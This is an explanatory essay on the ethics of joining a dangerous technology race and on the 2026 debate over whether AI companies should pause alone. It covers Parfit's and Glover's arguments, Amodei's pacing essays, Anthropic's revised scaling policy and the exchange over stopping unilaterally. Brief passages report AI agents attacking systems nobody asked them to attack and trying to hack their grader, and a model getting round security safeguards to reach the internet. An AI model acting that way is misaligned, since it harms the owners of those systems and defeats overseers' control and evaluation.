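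It doesn't follow that everyone who joins acts wrongly. Suppose somebody has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. A passer-by can save another person's life, but only in a way that kills the poisoned man at once and without pain. Parfit thinks the passer-by should do it, because the man is about to die anyway. A careful builder who joins a race to make disaster less likely could claim to be in the same position. But nobody can undo the poisoning, whereas the builder's rivals can still change their minds, and the builder's decision may influence theirs.

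Parfit later withdrew part of his argument. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that the two gunmen act wrongly together, but that neither acts wrongly individually if we consider only the difference each one made. Whether they deserve blame is a separate question. He added that if refusing can do no harm, a person should refuse whenever there is the slightest chance that enough others will too. The difficult cases are those in which refusing alone makes things worse.

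### Five firms that would rather not race

Imagine five firms that could each build a dangerous technology and care only about avoiding a catastrophe. Each believes that its own version would have a 10 per cent chance of causing one, and that any rival's version would have a 20 per cent chance. The first firm to finish determines the outcome, and all the firms that race are equally likely to be first. Each firm sees the risk of catastrophe like this:

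| Rivals racing | Risk if the firm stays out | Risk if the firm joins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% |
| 1 | 20% | 15% |
| 2 | 20% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 20% | 17.5% |
| 4 | 20% | 18% |

A firm that expects all four rivals to race will join them, because joining appears to cut the risk from 20 to 18 per cent. All five firms reason this way, so all five race. Yet if each could have relied on the others to stay out, none would have started and the risk would have been zero. This is a five-player assurance game. In the terms of Parfit's draft, each firm does the best it can given what the others do, but together they do much worse than they could.

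Each firm also thinks it is twice as safe as the rest, and they can't all be right. If they are equally dangerous, the risk is the same whether four or five race, so the fifth firm doesn't reduce it by joining.

A firm can have reason to stay out without being very confident that its rivals will. Suppose its four rivals will either all race or all stay out. Joining lowers the risk by 2 percentage points if they race and raises it by 10 if they don't, so the firm should stay out if it thinks there is more than a one in six chance that they will stay out too. If the danger is instead that just one rival will race, the threshold rises to one in three.

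A firm can pause without leaving for good. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause in which an AI company stops training more capable models but resumes if the others don't follow. The company might lose some of its lead, but it would find out whether its rivals were waiting for someone else to stop first. Parfit (1984) argued that anyone who could persuade such a group to do better ought to do so.

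### A rule that every rival can use

People often answer "someone else will do it" by asking what would happen if everyone thought that way. Immanuel Kant made a similar question central to his ethics. In the example, asking this question leads to the right answer, because no firm would want all five to race.

But the answer depends on how one describes the act. Glover sets out an argument by the philosopher David Lyons. It would be terrible if every biologist worked on chemical weapons, but it would make no difference if biologists took such jobs only when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them. That is the same answer as for a single biologist. Versions of the test that ignore what others will do avoid this problem, but following them can be disastrous. In Glover's example, a country in a nuclear stand-off follows such a version, disarms alone and is wiped out.

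Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, revived the objection on 28 November in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), a reply to the writer Scott Alexander. Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) had rejected the approach called "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA) and defended a fallback in which careful AI companies keep ahead of careless ones and use their lead to work on safety. Buterin compared this fallback with an American entrepreneur's openly jingoistic post and wrote that the two plans "amount to basically the exact same thing". Both, in his view, rest on the argument that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we must build it before the bad guys do.

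Every rival can say this about itself. Buterin borrows a distinction from one of Alexander's older essays, in which Alexander called logic an asymmetric weapon because it works better for people who are right, and violence a symmetric one because it works equally well for anybody. Buterin thinks the plan to race betrays the ideals of that essay. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he also argued that the plan could make safety-focused laboratories distrust one another. That would be a serious flaw, because the plan relies on them to pause together.

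The objection shows that a builder's confidence in itself is poor evidence, since its rivals are just as confident, but not that all builders are equally dangerous. In 1942 both the Allies and the Nazis could have said that they had to get the atomic bomb first, but the Allies had a much better case. A stricter rule would let a company join a race only if a more dangerous rival was already in it and outsiders had confirmed that the company was safer, so nobody would start a race if everyone followed the rule.

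People who refuse to compare outcomes may leave the worst builder in charge. If four of five firms withdrew on principle and the fifth was reckless, the reckless firm would shape the technology, and everyone else would live with the result.

### Ukraine, the militias and the doomsday company

Alexander made a similar point in his reply to Buterin. He wrote that he would prefer a pause agreed by everyone, or failing that a pause among the most careful companies. But if bargaining fails, he doesn't think people should press the better side to surrender, and he offered four analogies:

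- He considers both American parties dishonest but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out and let the Republicans win.
- He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert, or arms makers to stop supplying Ukraine.
- He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but doesn't think one should do so while its enemies keep theirs.
- He wishes nobody used Twitter, but if honest people left, bad people would dominate public debate.

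On 3 December Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, answered with four of his own:

- Drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy.
- A country plans to seize power by threatening a nuclear war that would kill everyone, and another builds the same arsenal so that it can make the threat first.
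- A social media platform is so addictive that its users are dying, and a rival builds an equally deadly one that it promises to fix once everybody has joined.
- A company working on AI safety starts building a doomsday device because its competitor is building one and its own staff are more upstanding.

The two men disagree mainly about whether the better side's victory would itself be dangerous. Ukraine can win its war without destroying the world, but Pace's rival platform kills its users just as the original does. Nuclear weapons are Alexander's closest analogy to AI, but a country can keep them as a deterrent without firing them, whereas an AI company in his plan means to finish and release its system. Alexander can answer that a careful company's AI would be less likely to kill anyone, but that depends on how well the company's safety work succeeds, which can't be established by analogy.

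Pace's first two cases also put the reader in charge of a government that can punish both sides and has good reason to. A citizen who expects the cartels to win because the government is too weak to stop anyone has a much harder choice. That citizen's position is closer to the one Alexander was writing about.

### Expected harm, permission and blame

George could slow the research by taking the job and still be acting wrongly. Whether joining lowers the expected harm depends on facts such as the replacement rate, but whether it is permissible also depends on whether some acts are wrong even when they prevent something worse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says he doesn't generally believe in absolute moral rules but that building something that might kill everyone does seem to break one. People who agree still have to say how large the chance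 must be before the rule applies, since almost every technology carries some risk.

Blame depends largely on what people had reason to believe. In an example from Parfit's draft, ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts as flood water rises, and a rescuer has no idea which. Closing the first gate saves all ten if they are in the first shaft and none if they are in the second. Closing the second gate does the reverse, and closing the third saves nine in either case. The rescuer should close the third gate, although one of the other two would certainly have saved all ten. Parfit thinks nobody should blame people for outcomes they couldn't have foreseen. By that standard, the scientists who warned Roosevelt about a German bomb did nothing blameworthy, even though Germany never came close to building one. A company that joins a race because it assumes, without ever checking, that it is more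 careful than its rivals has much less of an excuse.

If the technology causes a disaster, the builder can't clear itself of blame just by showing that someone else would have built it. Parfit saw no injustice in punishing both gunmen as severely as a successful murderer if each had meant to kill. A builder that had good grounds to think it was reducing the danger deserves far less blame than the gunmen. Our judgment of people can also differ from our judgment of their choices. Glover, for example, thought it possible to admire people who refuse and still consider their refusal a mistake.

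### The motive to believe in inevitability

George needs the money, so he has a motive to believe that his colleague would take the job. Companies that profit from a technology have a similar motive to believe that nobody can stop it. Buterin (2025), in *Galaxy brain resistance*, calls this way of arguing "inevitabilism". His example is a social media post that claims full automation of the economy will happen eventually and concludes that people should therefore hasten it. He thinks most such arguments rationalise a conclusion that the speaker had already reached for selfish or emotional reasons. He judges a style of argument by how hard it is to use in defence of whatever one has already decided. "Someone else will do it" does badly on this test, since it would also excuse Glover's hired killer.

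Glover considered a similar worry about his own view. Most people don't calculate consequences carefully and tend to favour themselves, so if everyone reasoned as he recommends, the results might be terrible. He thought people were less foolish than this suggests. He also replied that a moral theory can consistently require its followers to keep some of its conclusions secret. A company can't use this second reply if it recruits engineers by publicly arguing that someone else would do the work anyway.

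A belief can be true even if someone has a motive to hold it. George's colleague may really be waiting for the job. People who refuse have motives too, such as a clear conscience or the admiration of their friends. George could check whether anyone else has applied, and a company could check whether its rivals have the staff and money to take over its work.

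## The dispute over slowing AI in 2026

Several AI companies have the staff and money to take over a rival's work. In 2026, people inside and outside these companies argued over whether one company should slow down or stop on its own. Much of the argument was about Anthropic, which builds some of the most capable AI models and also warns that such models could cause a catastrophe. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published three long essays on the subject during the year.

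### Amodei's case for building

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) described the arrival of powerful AI as a rite of passage, "both turbulent and inevitable". He thought companies should obviously take voluntary precautions. He wanted governments to begin with limited rules because he thought regulations often worsen the problem they are meant to solve, an argument Hirschman called the perversity thesis. But he saw a decent chance that much stronger action would eventually be justified if the evidence of danger became stronger and more specific.

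By September Amodei was calling for a slowdown, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

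Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks they made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Slowing down to study them would have been like trying to learn about human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Under what he calls pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had.

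His reasons for building AI at all follow the argument that refusal only changes who builds it. He wrote in September that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, and that a careful company can lower the risk for the whole industry by starting a "race to the top".

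In a race to the top, a careful company is supposed to publish its safety methods so that others can adopt them. Its good practices are also supposed to attract skilled staff, which leads competitors to copy them so as not to lose recruits. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided their choice. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The simple model of refusal left out this effect, because in it a rival's work was equally harmful whether or not the careful company joined.

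Amodei concedes that the race to the top works best when the careful company leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic's participation therefore helps only if it makes other companies safer by enough to outweigh the speed it adds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race for speed as well as a race to the top, and that even its own safety standards are far too low. He also cites Amodei's remark that a company can raise others' standards without leading, though less strongly. If so, Anthropic could drop back a little and keep some of that influence while accelerating the field less.

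Amodei still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and people can build it safely. The last two would count against a pause even if every country joined it, so competition doesn't fully explain his position. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. This fits the rest of his case, because a careful builder would then be no better than a careless one, and refusing would do less harm even if others did all of the work instead.

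In an earlier essay, he compared AI's progress to a bus that people could steer but not stop. He now thinks people must also "slow down enough to navigate it safely", which assumes they can change when a technology arrives as well as what form it takes.

### Which practices spread

The best-documented example of a practice spreading is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. It defined levels of capability at which a model would become more dangerous, and the safeguards each level required. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months. Some companies also introduced filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.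 In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes such policies as a foundation for these laws.

The timing fits Anthropic's account but doesn't prove it. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so some of them might have written policies anyway. These practices also demanded fairly little, since a company can publish a risk policy and filter questions about pathogens without falling behind its competitors.

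Practices that require more sacrifice from a company have been less successful. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model for two purposes, its rivals accepted the department's terms within ten weeks. Anthropic has also withdrawn the promise in its own policy that required the most sacrifice.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

According to GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Later versions kept this pledge until February 2026, when Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped the pledge, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

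The wording of the policy supports that report. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains that the company had previously promised to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Anthropic now plans to carry out one set of measures regardless of its competitors, including protections against weapons misuse and close monitoring of its own AI development. It recommends a second set of stricter measures for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its refusal is now conditional, because it has promised to keep to the stricter measures when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. The July version was still in force on 2 December, according to Anthropic.

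The company's reason is that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It acknowledges that this has not happened yet.

Besides facing competition, Anthropic found that it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one of its thresholds. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory trials also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Some of the later safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft by the most capable states, may be impossible for any company to achieve alone.

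This history is evidence against the race to the top on the most important commitment, the promise to stop. That promise is worth more than a promise to publish a report, but competition weakened it instead of spreading it. Anthropic dropped the promise but still slowed down later in the year.

### The November exchange

The argument over stopping alone came to a head at the start of November, when Scott Alexander published his case against stopping unilaterally and raising awareness (SURA). By his definition, quoted by Mowshowitz, its supporters hold that:

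- AI companies that take the danger seriously must stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Employees who take it seriously should quit, including those who work on safety.
- Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect China or others to carry on.

Alexander mainly objects that this approach has no plan for what happens if the race continues. He wants a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, and that everything would then depend on his fallback of keeping careful companies ahead. That fallback requires companies full of people who worry about the danger. He argues that if those people have all resigned and the careful companies have closed, the campaign for a pause will have ruined the fallback.

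Mowshowitz agrees that a global pause is unlikely and that many of the good outcomes would come from the fallback. He calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he expects a reasonable version of the campaign to help the fallback too, though he admits the effect of a little more campaigning is hard to predict. He also thinks people obviously affect public awareness when they leave a major laboratory and publicly explain why. The disagreement is partly about how replaceable these people are. If a company can replace a safety researcher with someone equally worried and able, a resignation does little harm to the fallback. If worried researchers are scarce, it does more harm, but it probably also attracts more attention.

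Others attacked SURA for a different reason. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), the blogger Nicholas Decker argues that companies can afford costly precautions only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, he says, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. Mechanize, whose founders wrote the essay on inevitability, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

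Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander chose a position that was too easy to attack. Irving defends a temporary pause that ends if nobody follows. The company that pauses would move the staff who make models more capable to safety and product work instead of dismissing them. It can define the pause to suit how its own teams work, which is much simpler than negotiating a definition that fits every rival.

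Irving also disputes the idea that companies would be more willing to make a conditional promise, to pause if others do, than to simply pause. That promise would oblige a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and why, and he thinks companies seldom act on such evidence. Under his own proposal, a company must still judge whether others have followed, but only after it has paused, so the uncertainty can't prevent the pause from starting.

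*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) applies similar reasoning to countries. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development. He and his colleagues want the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. They would have the United States resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. Even then, they would want it to go as slowly as it could without losing to China, and to look for ways to slow China down.

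| Position | First step | If rivals carry on |
|---|---|---|
| SURA, as Alexander defines it | Stop alone and warn the public | Stay stopped |
| Alexander | Seek a global pause, or one among careful companies | Careful companies keep ahead and use their lead for safety |
| Irving | One company pauses its capability research | Resume |
| Lifland | Pause AI research and negotiate with China | Resume as slowly as possible |
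| Amodei | Slow down without halting, and ask for laws | Continue with precautions |

The last four differ less than the tone of the debate suggests, since all of them would allow some building if rivals raced. They disagree about whether to stop first and see what rivals do or keep building until there is an agreement. Buterin's moral objection to Alexander's fallback would apply to some degree to all four.

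Whether to slow AI depends on how dangerous the next models are and how long it would take to make them safe. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland and his colleagues think that reducing the risks that far would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require China's agreement.

### What a three-month lead allows

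The time one party can gain by acting alone depends on who is behind it and by how much. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*), so three months is a reasonable example of a lead.

A leading company that pauses alone delays frontier AI by the length of its pause or the length of its lead, whichever is shorter, if its competitors keep to their usual speed. Suppose a company with a three-month lead stops for six months. Its competitors catch up after three months and then move ahead, so the most capable AI is delayed by three months instead of six, and the company ends its pause three months behind. The shortest delay Amodei hopes for is a year, four times as long as the delay in this example.

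Anthropic has tested a small version of this. It put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect its models from theft and to improve the new one's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its makers intend. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", and six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead. But Lifland and his colleagues used a model to estimate that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though they think this is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, and the postponed model can use the results. If they are right, Anthropic also loses much less than six weeks of its lead. The extra time for security is valuable whether or not they are right.

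Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors. Lifland and his colleagues expect this to slow progress more than the six-week delay, because the wait recurs with every such model. They estimate that if Anthropic kept it up throughout a period of very rapid progress, AI would fully take over AI research about two weeks later than it otherwise would, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make the wait 60 to 90 days for everyone. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that this would delay the takeover of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months, and they recommend an even longer wait. All these estimates are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

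### Would the followers keep up?

The three-month calculation assumes that followers would progress as fast without a leader as they do behind one. We can't tell from the current lag whether they would. In the table's scenario, the leader stops for good with a three-month lead. The table shows how long its followers would take to reach the level the leader would have reached in a year.

| Followers' speed, compared with usual | Time to draw level | Time to reach the later level | Delay caused by the leader's stop |
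|---|---|---|---|
| 125% | 2.4 months | 12 months | None |
| 100% | 3 months | 15 months | 3 months |
| 75% | 4 months | 20 months | 8 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 30 months | 18 months |

If the followers' speed halves, the same three-month lead produces a delay of a year and a half. If they speed up by a quarter because the leader's customers, investors and staff move to them, the leader's stop causes no delay.

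One reason to expect Chinese companies to slow down is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models. Distillation helps a follower approach the leader's level but is much less help in going beyond it. If American companies stopped training new models but kept selling their current ones, Chinese companies could still catch up quickly, then slow down once they had no stronger models to distill.

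Computing power also limits Chinese companies. China has plenty of energy, but its leading AI chipmaker, Huawei, makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips use more energy than Nvidia's for the same work. Chinese companies can now avoid the largest and most expensive experiments by learning from American results. With fewer chips, they would probably find it hard to take over those experiments if American companies slowed down.

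Export controls add to the shortage of chips. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and Amodei wants to keep the restrictions while seeking Chinese cooperation on safety. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei supports three further bills on chips and argues that America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. But the controls also give Chinese companies a reason to develop substitutes, as American rules did for European satellite makers. Those substitutes may be able to run finished models before they can train new ones, so the controls could keep limiting what China can do at the frontier.

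These constraints don't slow other American companies, which have plenty of chips and train their own leading models. If Anthropic stopped alone, its nearest rivals could probably continue at the same speed or faster. If all the leading American companies stopped together, the companies behind them would be mostly Chinese, with less computing power and nobody ahead of them to copy. The claim that others would carry on is therefore stronger against a single company's pause than against a national one, although people usually cite China as the main reason not to stop.

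The lag between public models may also be misleading, because companies may have stronger models they haven't released. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models. If its research continues, the public gap will shrink, but the gap that includes unreleased models may not.

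### Who checks, and who decides

A rival deciding whether to follow a pause needs to know that the pause is real. The first step in Amodei's September plan is for each leading company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others and has begun working with such evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

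The political communication scholar Dave Karpf rejects the comparison with bank supervisors. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he points out that banks accept supervisors because governments require them and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company can send away evaluators it has invited. The evaluators would also work beside company employees who earn far more, and many might hope to be hired there themselves. He thinks the relationship would resemble the one between the energy company Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved its misleading accounts.

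More broadly, Karpf objects to companies setting the pace at all. He believes Amodei is sincere, but observes that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf would rather have government agencies enforce rules and make companies pay for the harm they cause. His criticism is persuasive about voluntary oversight but less so about Amodei's full plan, because Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every leading company. By November, he was also proposing that the government be able to block the training or release of a dangerous model.

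The proposals also differ on what the evaluators would measure. Amodei would hold back a model whose capabilities had outpaced its safeguards, while Lifland and his colleagues see more promise in capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds supports a cap, since inspectors can probably measure computing power more reliably than they can judge whether a model is dangerous. But a cap would be cruder, because it would also restrict harmless research unless someone could distinguish it from dangerous research.

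Checking China's compliance would be much harder than checking a company that has invited evaluators in. Amodei puts global coordination last of his three steps and writes that governments must take the difficulty of verification seriously. Evaluators with an employee's access could learn how a company trains its models as well as whether it has paused. Both countries would therefore have the reason to resist inspection that Coe and Vaynman describe. Checks on chips might reveal less. As introduced in 2025, the Chip Security bill, one of the three that Amodei supports, would have required exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced chips.

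### What companies and governments had agreed by December

By early December two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, had slowed down, each setting the terms of its own delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Anthropic's delay, which runs until at least January, did not follow an incident. Amodei describes such steps as voluntary and hopes to formalise them over time. Because OpenAI had its own reason to delay, the two delays don't show that one company led the other to slow down.

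*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work. The company plans to publish policy proposals on the pace of AI research by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). On the day of Amodei's November essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits, which would change over time, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

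Governments had agreed on less. The United States and China had arranged a hotline for reporting AI incidents, and a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended steps like Amodei's embedded evaluators for the rest of the industry, as Amodei notes. American states had so far led in regulating AI, according to Lotz, and politicians in Washington were still debating whether a federal law should override state laws.
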